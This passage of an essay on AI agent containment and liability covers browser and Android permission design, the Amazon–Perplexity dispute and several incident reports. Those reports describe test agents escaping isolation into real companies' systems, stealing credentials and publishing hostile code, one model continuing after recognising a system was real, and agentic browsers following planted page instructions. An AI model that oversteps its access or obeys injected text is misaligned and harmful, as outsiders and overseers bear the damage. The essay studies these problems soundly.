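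A service owner can also be the party that can prevent the harm most easily, even though it may be the victim. Railway's 48-hour hold on deletions protects its customers from careless agents, whichever company made them.

The party that chooses the precautions also needs to bear the losses. If the law made vendors pay for outsiders' losses but let users keep full control, users in the example would still pick full access. The vendor would have to withdraw that setting or charge for it. Suppose it charged each user the expected outside loss: 1 for the sandbox, 10 for approved sites and 60 for full access. Users would then be left with 54, 65 and 25, and would choose approved sites even with every setting still available. An insurer could do the same through its premiums. The vendor or insurer would have to know how much harm each setting causes, and nobody has good figures for that yet.

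### What happened to other people's systems

In the PocketOS case, most of the loss fell on PocketOS, which could have prevented it by not storing a token with such broad permissions. That is roughly where the loss should fall under Calabresi's test, but the car-rental companies that relied on PocketOS's software had no say in how it stored the token.

The better-documented cases of harm to complete outsiders come from AI companies' own tests. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and found six in which a model had got into other organisations' real systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, where they had to break into a made-up company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions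 told each model it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm providing the test environments. The earliest incidents date from April, and neither company knew of the open connection until the July review.

The six runs did quite different amounts of damage:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.
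- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a package of hostile code on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's own security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its infrastructure.
- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

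Anthropic and Irregular had set the boundary, and organisations with no part in the tests bore the cost. Of the three whose infrastructure the models entered, Anthropic managed to reach two, and neither had noticed anything. In the terms of the example, the share of the loss that would have come back to Anthropic was zero until Anthropic chose to look. (It did look, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone.)

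In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model recognised that the system was real and carried on. Anthropic notes that only its newest model stopped, and that it cannot tell from three separate incidents whether newer models are safer. Outsiders' protection depended on the model's judgement about where it was, because the technical limit everyone was relying on did not exist.

Anthropic's models used a connection that somebody had left open, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that was meant to be isolated. They then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 secrets, such as passwords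 and keys, stored on OpenAI's own systems.

The damage could have been far wider, because so many people download software and models from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. The AI Incident Database lists reports by Reuters and Wired that the agents also compromised a customer of the technology company Modal Labs, along with several other outside accounts and services.

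Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed its part. OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until a week after the breach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called constantly watching agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" in Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026), and was unsure why any leading AI company would not do it.

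Rather than sue, Delangue asked OpenAI to publish a full record of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million worth of computing power for Hugging Face's community to build defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* calls both requests unusual. By 30 July OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI*.

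| Case | Who had set the boundary | Who bore the cost | What came back to those who had set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | PocketOS, by storing the token; Railway, by making it so broad | PocketOS and the companies using its software | Most of the loss, for PocketOS |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic and Irregular | Three organisations, and others that installed the package | Nothing until Anthropic's own review; then a halt to its cyber tests |
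| OpenAI's test | OpenAI | Hugging Face, a Modal Labs customer and others | Publicity that Fortune says is costing OpenAI millions; Delangue's two requests |

OpenAI faced some consequences because its victim was well known, noticed quickly and had a chief executive whom reporters call. The third organisation in Anthropic's review had none of these advantages, and Anthropic had still not managed to contact it when the review came out.

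In the AI companies' cases, Calabresi's test fairly clearly puts the burden on whoever is testing the agent, because they can check beforehand whether a supposedly sealed machine can reach the internet. Anthropic lists that check, along with live monitoring, among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. If the tester doesn't take such precautions, every organisation on the internet has to be ready for an agent it has never heard of. The victims could have done more too. Anthropic believes that the security company's scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. But a precaution is seldom the cheapest option when thousands of organisations must each take it.

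These tests are a poor guide to how often ordinary agents harm strangers. The testers had told the models to attack something, and Anthropic ran its models without the safeguards it adds for the public, which it says would have blocked this behaviour. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports similar escapes at Google and Meta, and says many researchers at these companies think hundreds or even thousands more may have happened over the summer. The escapes have since led US agencies to issue voluntary guidance on such tests.

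The cases are evidence against concluding from the externality argument that outsiders would be safe if vendors made the decisions. No customer was responsible in either company's tests. The vendor had chosen the task, the model and the boundary, or had chosen the partner that built the boundary. It had as much expertise as anyone, and other people still bore much of the harm. Damage by agents that customers configured is probably under-reported, since few customers would review 141,006 runs and publish what they found.

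### Tasks that affect nobody else

Many users could reasonably reply that their agents don't act on systems other people depend on. A rule written for dangerous tasks would needlessly slow down an agent that sorts holiday photos or drafts a report.

The example supports them up to a point. For a private task, other people's losses might be 0 in the sandbox, 1 with approved sites and 5 with full access. The totals are 55, 74 and 80, so full access is best overall, and the user would have picked it anyway. Full access beats approved sites overall whenever it adds less than 10 to other people's losses, so outsiders' interests can't justify a limit on everything an agent does.

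It is hard to tell which tasks are private. The capture-the-flag exercises were supposed to affect nobody, but they did because the machines were not really offline. What an agent can do to other people depends more on what it can reach than on its purpose. A user's own folders may also contain other people's information, such as the client's payroll, and an agent that leaks it harms those people even if it changes nothing outside the laptop.

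So the limits that outsiders can fairly ask for mostly apply where the agent reaches beyond the user's own systems. They cover sending data out, publishing software, changing anything on someone else's machine, and using credentials that open such a machine. In the bug fix, the agent can read the code, rewrite the function and run the tests without affecting outsiders, provided the tests use a copy of the data and no live credentials. Outsiders can be affected once the push triggers a deployment.

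A user who works in a disposable container loses little under such limits, because she can still let the agent do anything inside the container. Someone whose agent reads hundreds of websites for a research project would lose more if each new address needed approval. Reading a public page rarely harms its owner, so a limit meant to protect outsiders could allow reading and restrict what the agent sends or changes. Some owners may object even to this, because they do not want agents on their sites at all.

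### An agent the shopper wants and the shop does not

Amazon is the most prominent of these owners, and its dispute with Perplexity concerns the assistant in Comet, Perplexity's web browser. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not authorise Perplexity's AI products to interact with its store. Browsers normally send each website a label, called a user-agent string, that names the software making the request. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

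Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. Amazon alleges in its complaint that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the barrier, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon formally demanded in October that Perplexity stop, and sued in November.

Amazon (2025) made three main complaints in its letter. It said Comet gave customers a worse experience, for example by not offering to add an item to a delivery already on its way. It objected that Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. It also said that Perplexity, by hiding the agent, interfered with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks. Perplexity answered that credentials stay on the user's own computer and that users may choose their own assistants. It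 said Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Amazon was also developing its own shopping agents.

Some of these arguments concern harm only to the user. If Comet misses a chance to combine deliveries, the shopper is inconvenienced but can go back to shopping by hand. Amazon does lose money from lost advertising, but it also loses money when shoppers ignore adverts, and businesses are not normally entitled to protection from that. Amazon's strongest argument is security, because fraud in customers' accounts can cost both Amazon and the customer money, and it is harder to spot when a legitimate agent tries to look like a person.

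On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the data they had gathered. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the federal anti-hacking statute by continuing to access those systems after Amazon told it by letter to stop (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). Under this reasoning, the owner's refusal outweighs the user's permission. Perplexity appealed, arguing that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users" (filing quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026), and the appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

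The appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The Comet browser runs on the shopper's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The judges attributed the access to the shopper because only the browser exchanges anything with Amazon.

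They were also wary of the consequences, because the statute carries criminal penalties and a ruling for Amazon could have exposed shoppers to prosecution for using an assistant. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

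This reasoning has little to do with who suffers when an agent causes damage. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers advise agent companies to avoid direct connections between their own servers and other people's websites. A company whose agent works through a browser on the company's own servers, as ChatGPT's agent mode does, might therefore face a different legal outcome for the same purchase. Vendors now have a legal reason to run agents on users' computers, whether or not that is the best place to contain them.

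The ruling also left Amazon with other options. The judges did not consider claims in tort, the law of wrongful harm, and a footnote says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman points out on his blog that this may shift the legal risk to shoppers. He also sees a policy conflict. If every website could make its preferences about access legally binding, people might incur serious liability just by browsing without checking the terms first. But website owners need some power to keep out hostile visitors, and he expects them to claim more of it than they need.

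On 10 September the appeals court rejected another challenge from Amazon and left the court's August ruling in place. Amazon returned to the lower court on 21 September with an amended complaint that relies more on contract law than hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, on the evening of 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it.

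Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon's spokesperson said shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", as food delivery apps do with restaurants. So the position in late September was that a vendor was not hacking when its agent acted for a shopper, at least if the agent worked as Comet does. Amazon remained free to block any agent it could recognise and to argue that using one breaks its terms.

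### What an owner could do with an agent's identity

Requiring agents to operate openly is separate from requiring them to respect a system owner's refusal, and it is easier to defend. An owner who cannot tell agents from users must either let an agent do everything its user may do or block anything that looks automated, including some people by mistake.

The Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, described this gap in comments to NIST, the US standards institute. According to a summary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the coalition thinks that existing bot-detection tools are built mainly to block automation and cannot confirm that a real customer sent a bot. It wants a way to distinguish between people, authorised agents and malicious bots.

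The coalition's proposals would work roughly as follows. The user authorises an agent for one task, such as buying printer paper. The agent receives its own credential, cryptographically tied to her, and never handles her password. It gives the shop proof of whose agent it is and what she has allowed. The shop checks the proof, decides what to permit and logs the agent's actions separately from hers. If the agent then orders a television, the log shows that the order went beyond what she had authorised.

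This would let owners grant partial access instead of choosing between full access and none. A shop could let agents search and fill a basket but ask the customer to confirm the payment. The freelancer's client could keep her agent out of the customer records. Each owner would set part of the containment boundary on its own system, where the damage would occur.

Identifying agents would also make liability work better. In the three-setting example, the user would change her choice only if she bore at least 20% of others' losses. She bore 15% in the earlier calculation, largely because victims could not always trace the agent. If they always could, her share would rise to 30%. The coalition also wants records good enough to reconstruct a failure and assign responsibility, whether someone stole the agent's identity, set it up wrongly or let it exceed its authority.

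NIST was still working on the subject in the autumn of 2026. Its cybersecurity blog has been running a series on how agents should identify themselves, prove that identity and receive permission to act. The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), appeared on 27 October.

An identity scheme restrains only the agents that use it. The Claude models in Anthropic's tests used other people's credentials to get further into real systems, and an agent that does this looks to the system's owner like the person whose credentials it is using. System owners would still need ordinary security against agents that have escaped or whose operators are hostile.

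System owners can also use identification against users. An owner that can recognise every agent can refuse insecure ones, but also those that compete with its own. Perplexity had reason to hide its assistant, because Amazon would have blocked it as soon as it was identified. To prevent this, Zhang and Xu propose a certification scheme under which platforms could not turn away agents that meet agreed standards. The scheme would be better suited to a shop as large as Amazon than to the freelancer's client, a small company with one server. That company has no agent of its own to protect from competition and should be able to refuse any agent it likes.

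## What browser sandboxes show about taking the choice from users

Browser makers faced a similar choice long before anyone sold AI agents. Opening a web page usually means running a stranger's code, and browser makers at first asked users which strangers to trust.

ActiveX, a Microsoft technology from 1996, let a web page supply a component made of ordinary Windows code. Internet Explorer told the user who had signed the component and asked whether to install it. An approved component ran with all of the user's privileges, so it could read or delete their files and install more software. The signature identified the publisher but did not limit what the code could do, and users often had to decide whether to grant this access knowing little more than a company's name.

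Even a sensible approval could go wrong, because a hostile page might exploit a flaw in a component the user had installed for a legitimate site. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, reports that in the year to July 2008 Microsoft patched 15 Internet Explorer flaws that let attackers run arbitrary code, four of which involved ActiveX.

### Chrome's 2008 design

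Most browsers of the time ran as a single program with broad access to the computer. If a page exploited a flaw in one, the attacker could often do whatever the user could, without any prompt. Barth and his co-authors, who worked at Google, describe a different design, which Google used in Chrome. (Chromium is the open-source project behind it.)

They divided the browser in two. The browser kernel acts for the user: it keeps the passwords and cookies and deals with the operating system. The rendering engine acts for the web: it interprets pages and runs their scripts, inside a sandbox. The engine can reach the disk, the network or the screen only by sending the kernel one of a small set of requests. Opening a page works like this:

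1. The engine requests an address. The kernel allows ordinary web addresses but, for most engines, refuses addresses of files on the user's disk.
2. The kernel downloads the page and passes it to the engine without interpreting it.
3. The engine interprets the page, runs its scripts and draws the result as an image in memory.
4. The kernel copies the image to the screen.
5. When the user types, the kernel receives the keystrokes first and forwards them only if the user is typing in the page.

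Image decoders have often had security flaws, so the kernel has the engine decode even the small icon beside a site's address and send back a plain bitmap.

Some pages have a legitimate need for a file, such as an email site when the user attaches a photo. In Chrome, the user picks the photo in a window that the kernel controls, and the kernel treats that choice as permission to upload that one file, without an added permission prompt. Cowork's folder picker works on the same principle, since the user sets the boundary by choosing what to share.

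Barth and colleagues estimated the benefit by taking 129 flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in a year and working out where each would have occurred in Chromium. Of the 54 that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 would have been inside the sandbox. More sandboxing would have added little, because most of the comparable flaws in the browser kernel involved requests that a browser has to make to the operating system. They acknowledge that counting flaws is a rough measure, and they were assessing their employer's product.

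Google launched Chrome with the sandbox turned on for every platform it supported, according to the Chromium Blog (2008). Users had little reason to object, because websites still worked. The engineers had run 10,115 compatibility tests, and Chromium passed 99% of them. They had also checked the 500 most popular sites by hand to fix whatever broke.

Even this fixed limit had a large exception at first. Google let plug-ins such as Flash Player run outside the sandbox by default, because confining them would have broken sites, and people would not have used a browser that couldn't play video. The plug-ins ran with the user's full privileges, so an attacker who found a flaw in one could still install malware.

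The sandbox also suited nearly everyone, because few people benefit when an unknown page can write to their disk. Google could therefore set one rule for all its users without knowing anything about them. Setting one rule is harder for a coding agent's vendor, because some of its customers gain a great deal from loose limits.

### Keeping websites apart

The 2008 sandbox protected the computer from websites but did much less to protect websites from one another. The same-origin policy, which the University of Washington dates to 1995, did that. A page's protocol, host name and port number together make up its origin. The policy prevents a script from one origin from reading another origin's data, so a hostile page in one tab cannot read the bank account open in the next.

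Chrome originally relied on the rendering engine to enforce the same-origin policy, so an attacker who took over the engine could get the cookies for every site and use them to access the user's logged-in sessions. Site isolation addresses this weakness by limiting each rendering process to data from a single site, even when one page embeds another site in a frame (Chromium, *Process Model and Site Isolation*, 2022).

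Isolation took a good deal of engineering. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) give the example of in-page search in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. Once embedded frames ran in separate processes, engineers had to rebuild the search to cover all of them without leaking information between sites. Users kept the feature because the vendors did this work.

### 25 million warnings

Browsers kept asking users when the software could not be sure of the danger. *Alice in Warningland*, by Akhawe and Felt, reports what people did with 25,405,944 security warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013. The data came from the normal browsing of people who had agreed to share usage statistics. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked past.

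| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

A certificate error means the browser could not verify a site's identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have misconfigured it, and the browser usually cannot distinguish the two. Clicking past the warning may therefore be reasonable. The malware and phishing warnings came from a list with very few false alarms, so almost everyone who clicked past one was taking a real risk.

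Part of the gap of 37 percentage points between the certificate warnings comes from how often each browser repeats a warning, rather than from Firefox users being more careful. Suppose someone turns back from one site with a faulty certificate and visits another nine times. Firefox by default remembers the exception, so it shows two warnings and the user clicks past one, a rate of 50%. Chrome at the time warned on every visit, so the same behaviour gave a rate of 90%.

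Chrome also didn't let users bypass the warning on some important sites. If everyone would have left those sites anyway, this could explain up to 15 points of the gap. Akhawe and Felt think the warnings' wording and appearance mattered too. Firefox's warning showed a policeman and called the connection untrusted.

Extra clicks seemed to matter little. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed them more often. Most people had apparently decided before the first click. An agent vendor may therefore gain little by adding an "Are you sure?" prompt to a dangerous option.

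Information helped when users saw it immediately. Chrome showed the specific fault in the warning itself, and users clicked past 81.8% of warnings about an unrecognised certificate issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Firefox showed the fault in a later dialogue, where it made little difference. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings.

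Expertise did not reliably make people more careful. Users of Chrome's daily test version, who are presumably more technical than most, clicked past 54.8% of malware warnings, more than twice the rate among users of the ordinary version.

Overall, these users did much better than Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. Browser warnings fill the page, most people seldom see one, and a malware warning is nearly always right. An agent's prompts are frequent and usually concern harmless actions, so they are more like Chrome's certificate warnings, which users mostly ignored.

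The setting may also explain some of the difference. In a 2007 laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt review, 53% of all participants clicked past a certificate warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own login details did. Anthropic's testers, like the participants who didn't use their own details, had nothing of their own at risk.

### A limit that the website sets

Browser makers and website owners eventually agreed on a way to stop users from clicking past certificate errors, called HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS). A website sends the browser an HSTS instruction over a secure connection. For as long as the site specifies, the browser then uses only encrypted connections to that site, and if the certificate is faulty, it shows an error with no button to continue. Because the instruction can't protect a first visit, browsers also come with a built-in list of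 sites whose owners have asked for this protection.

The standard *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)* (Hodges, 2012) has a section called "No User Recourse". An earlier draft, *Strict Transport Security*, gives the purpose as preventing users from accidentally weakening their own security. By 2013, HSTS and a related feature had made 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings impossible to bypass, compared with 1% of Firefox's.

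HSTS lets a service owner set a fixed limit in a browser that someone else wrote and that runs on a visitor's computer. The owner is well placed to set this limit because it knows whether its certificate should be valid, while a visitor can only guess. The limit covers only connections to the owner's site. The owner also has a reason to be careful, because letting the certificate expire locks out its own visitors.

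A bank could similarly declare that no agent may complete a transfer until the account holder confirms it. But sites' incentives don't always match their users' as well as they do with faulty certificates, where a website gains nothing by turning customers away. Amazon, for example, may well gain by turning away a competitor's shopping agent.

Removing a choice also annoys people who believe they can handle it. According to Microsoft's *Strict Transport Security*, Internet Explorer's developers heard many complaints, especially from technically skilled users, when they replaced a simple pop-up about certificate errors with a full-page warning, even though users could still bypass it.

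### What stayed adjustable

Browsers still leave several decisions to users and administrators. A site needs the user's permission to use the camera, the microphone or their location, because only the user knows whether they are about to join a video call. Users can also install extensions, which may read and change web pages. A company's administrator can restrict extensions and many other features on the machines the company manages.

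Developers also have command-line flags. In 2008 one of Chromium's flags tightened the boundary by putting plug-ins inside the sandbox, at the risk of making them unstable. Another, `--no-sandbox`, turns the sandbox off, much like Codex's `--yolo`. Ordinary users have no reason to want `--no-sandbox`, since web pages work just as well with the sandbox on. By contrast, many Claude Code users bypass its checks, which get in the way of their work.

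Extensions are the riskiest of these freedoms once an agent is involved. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that a malicious extension could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and other browsers. Some agents are extensions themselves. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome has permission to read pages on every site, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that it ran new scripts inside a page when they asked it to. A user who installs it gives one program access to all the sites that Chrome's engineers worked to keep separate.

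### An agent belongs on both sides

The Chromium design works because a web page needs very little of the user's authority. It has to display content and respond to clicks, and it can do both without reading the disk. The engineers could therefore put all the code that handled untrusted content inside a sandbox and keep nearly all the code that acted for the user outside it.

An agent doesn't fit on either side because it takes in pages that anyone may have written, as the rendering engine does, and also acts as the user, as the kernel does. People want agents because they can act as the user. Sood (2026), in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*, describes how Google's assistant can, with permission, use a person's logged-in accounts and saved credentials to contact landlords or compare flights. An agent confined as tightly as a web page could not contact the landlord.

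Agents also carry information between sites. The same-origin policy lets users copy text from one site and paste it into another, because they chose to do it, but it stops scripts from doing the same. An agent copies automatically, as a script does, but through the channels meant for a person, so the browser's existing checks don't catch it.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested five agentic browsers and found that all of them moved data between sites without authorisation, sometimes with no attacker involved. For example, a user might ask the agent to write a summary of a page into a text box on that page. If the page contains a frame from another site, the agent may summarise the frame too, which reveals the frame's contents to the site that hosts the page.

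They also built a guard that labels each piece of data with its origin and keeps the label when the agent rewrites the data. Before the agent enters labelled data on a different site, the guard stops it and prompts the user for approval. This eliminated violations on their benchmark and added only about 2% to 6% to the running time. But the guard treats any transfer the user approves as authorised. People want agents largely to move information between sites, so the guard could prompt users so often that they stop paying attention.

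### No common rules yet

Shared standards made it easier for browser makers to take decisions away from users. All the major browsers enforce the same-origin policy, with small differences, so web developers know what to expect and users keep the protection when they switch browsers.

Agents have nothing comparable. In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with agents in eight configurations, counting the two modes of OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas separately. Four configurations let the agent read a frame from another site: Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. The same four would also type into a page when the user asked. The other four did neither, although Atlas in its ordinary mode offered to switch to Agent Mode. In this small sample, the agents that could do more for the user were also the ones that crossed the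 boundary between sites.

Atlas in Agent Mode also followed instructions planted in a page, and the researchers used this to steal data from another site's frame. The same simple attempt failed on the other three, but only because their models refused it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise people to avoid browsers with agents for now.

Vendors also differ in what they publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found no documented containment for Perplexity's Comet apart from measures against prompt injection. Comet may have undocumented protections, but its users have no way of knowing.

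Engineers discussed common rules in November 2025 at W3C, a body that develops web standards. The draft minutes, W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), record no agreement. One participant proposed an "outer envelope" that does not depend on a model's judgement, such as a fixed set of sites where an agent may act for a given request. Another objected that a shop could still manipulate the agent into paying slightly too much, and that any trick that works on one copy of an agent works on all of them. A third suggested that the user grant access to, say, Gmail at the start of a task and that the agent stay logged out of everything else.

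Participants also considered letting websites mark content as sensitive, so that agents would leave it alone. A web developer pointed out that publishers who don't want agents reading their pages would mark everything.

### Chrome's own agent

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) details Google's attempt to extend Chrome's old boundaries to an agent. The design, published in December 2025, has two main parts. One is the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. It sees a description of each proposed action but not the web pages, so hostile text on those pages cannot reach it directly. Claude Code's automated reviewer uses much the same precaution.

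The other part, Agent Origin Sets, is closer to a containment boundary. For each task, a gating function determines which sites are relevant. The agent has read-only access to some of them and can also click and type on others. Chrome withholds the rest from the agent, including frames from unrelated sites.

Suppose a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe. The recipe site goes on the read-only list, and the supermarket goes on the list of sites where the agent can act. If a comment under the recipe contains an instruction to open the user's email, the email site should be on neither list, so Chrome blocks the visit. If the comment recommends the most expensive saffron, the agent can add it to the basket without leaving its boundary. If the user had also asked the agent to email the shopping list to a flatmate, the agent would have access to the email account, and a hostile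 comment could exploit that access too.

Unlike the 2008 sandbox, this boundary depends partly on a model's judgment. Chrome enforces the lists, but Parker explains that a variant of the Critic decides whether a new site belongs on them. The gating function does not read untrusted pages, which makes it harder to attack, but a model can still misjudge whether a site is relevant. Google, as the vendor, sets the mechanism, a model sets the boundary for each task, and the user influences that boundary through the request and by choosing which pages to share.

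Some of Google's checks don't depend on a model's judgement. The agent must get the user's confirmation before visiting sites on a list that includes banking and medical records sites. It also needs permission before Chrome signs in with a saved password, and the model never has direct access to the password. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause".

Google's first version implemented only part of the design. It tracked the sites where the agent could act but had no separate list of sites it could read. That probably explains why Roesner and Kohlbrenner, testing Chrome a few weeks later, found that its agent read frames from other sites. The full design would have hidden unrelated frames from the agent.

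The design was broadly the same in August 2026. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) lists the Critic, human approval for actions such as payments and mass emails, and a restriction to sites relevant to the task. It describes this restriction as a single limit, without Parker's distinction between reading and acting. *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by October Google had extended the feature to paying subscribers in India, on computers and Android phones.

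Company administrators can add another layer of protection by applying rules against data leaks to agents as well as employees, and Berschadski says an agent cannot open or export data that its employee isn't authorised to use. But a hostile page that takes control of the agent could still misuse whatever part of the employee's authority the task requires. Chrome's original sandbox was safe largely because it gave web pages almost none of the user's authority.

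## What mobile app permissions show about asking users

A phone app needs more of the user's authority than a web page does. A map has to know where the phone is, and a messaging app may need the user's contacts, so phone makers could not confine apps as tightly as Chrome confines pages. They set part of the boundary themselves and left another part to the user.

Android runs every app in a sandbox, and users never have to decide whether to turn it on. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains that Android gives each app its own user ID and process, much as a shared computer gives each person an account. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps the apps apart. By default, an app cannot read another app's data or dial the phone. Android has also taken some choices away from developers. Apps written for Android 9 or later cannot make their private files readable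 by every other app.

*The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), written from inside Google, describes a design in which the user, the app's developer and the operating system can each veto an action. Users control files in shared storage, apps control their own private folders, and the system controls records such as the list of granted permissions. On a company phone, the administrator's policy can count as a fourth party.

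Mayrhofer and colleagues also hold that an operating system must not leave detailed technical security decisions to users who lack the expertise to make them. Most people can decide whether a game should be able to read their contacts, but few could decide which kernel functions it may call, so Google made that decision for them. Anthropic reasoned the same way about shell commands in Cowork.

Users can still get around the sandbox by "rooting" a phone (modifying the system so that some programs run outside the sandbox), but that takes far more effort than typing `--yolo`.

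### From installation to the moment of use

Early versions of Android asked for all of an app's permissions before installation. The developer listed them in a file inside the app, the phone showed the list to the user, and the user could accept all of it or cancel. Apple's iOS asked while the app was running, and for far fewer permissions. In *How to Ask for Permission*, Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012) counted 124 permissions in Android's installation warnings, while iOS prompted for only two, location and notifications.

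Android 6.0, released in 2015, moved closer to iOS by prompting the user the first time an app requests a sensitive type of data. The user's answer applies from then on.

Android 11 made some of those answers temporary. For the camera, microphone and location, users can choose "Only this time", according to Android Developers. If the user refuses a permission twice, the app can no longer trigger the prompt. If an app goes unused for a few months, the system withdraws its sensitive permissions. Android Developers Blog (2021) announced that automatic withdrawal would also reach phones running Android 6 to 10, with a setting to turn it off for particular apps.

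Google can withdraw unused permissions without knowing anything about the individual user, because an app that needs one later can ask again. An agent vendor could treat old "don't ask again" rules the same way.

### The list at installation

Android showed people an app's permissions before they installed it, but few used the information. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online in 2011 and watched another 25 in person. The second group thought the study was about how people choose apps. Each of them picked and installed a coupon app on their own phone while thinking aloud, and the researchers then asked what had been on the previous screen.

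Of the 24 participants whose answers counted, 4 had looked at the permissions. Another 10 had not looked but knew the screen listed them, and 10 did not know the list existed. Three of those who knew about it said they used to read it but had stopped. In the online survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app, close to the 4 in 24 (16.7%) whom the researchers saw doing it.

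Understanding was no better. Only 8 of the 302 people surveyed correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow. A correct answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones, but about half of all answers included at least one correct option.

Some of the confusion came from the wording. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and people were nearly as likely to think it let an app charge their credit card as to think it let the app place calls. Even the researchers had misunderstood one permission. After writing a question about the camera, they discovered that any app could view the photo library without permission.

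A fifth of the people in the in-person study could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions. Felt and colleagues suggest that this careful minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews, since 22 of the 25 participants read reviews when choosing an app. That can work because everyone who installs an app sees the same list of permissions. But an agent's request to delete a particular folder appears once, to one person, so there are no reviews to consult.

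### What people would have refused

A list of permissions also doesn't show when an app will use them. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015), 36 people used modified Android phones as their own for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources, or more than 100,000 per person per day. Three-quarters of the requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running, mostly because the screen was off.

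Many of these requests were harmless checks, such as whether the phone was online. At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots from moments when an app had used one of a dozen more sensitive permissions, and asked whether they would have blocked it. Android had allowed all 423 of these requests, but participants said they would have blocked 149 of them (35%), and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one.

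In about half of the refusals, the participant thought the app did not need the data. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one said. Some apps may have had good reasons that users could not see. Participants would also have refused 43% of requests from apps they could not tell were running, compared with 29% of requests from apps they could tell were running.

Prompting users every time was impractical, because apps used the sensitive permissions about once every 20 seconds. By then iOS was prompting users the first time an app tried to access their location, contacts or photos. Wijesekera and colleagues doubted that asking once was enough. Someone who shares their location while looking at a map has not obviously agreed to let the app keep collecting it overnight.

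### Asking once or predicting the answer

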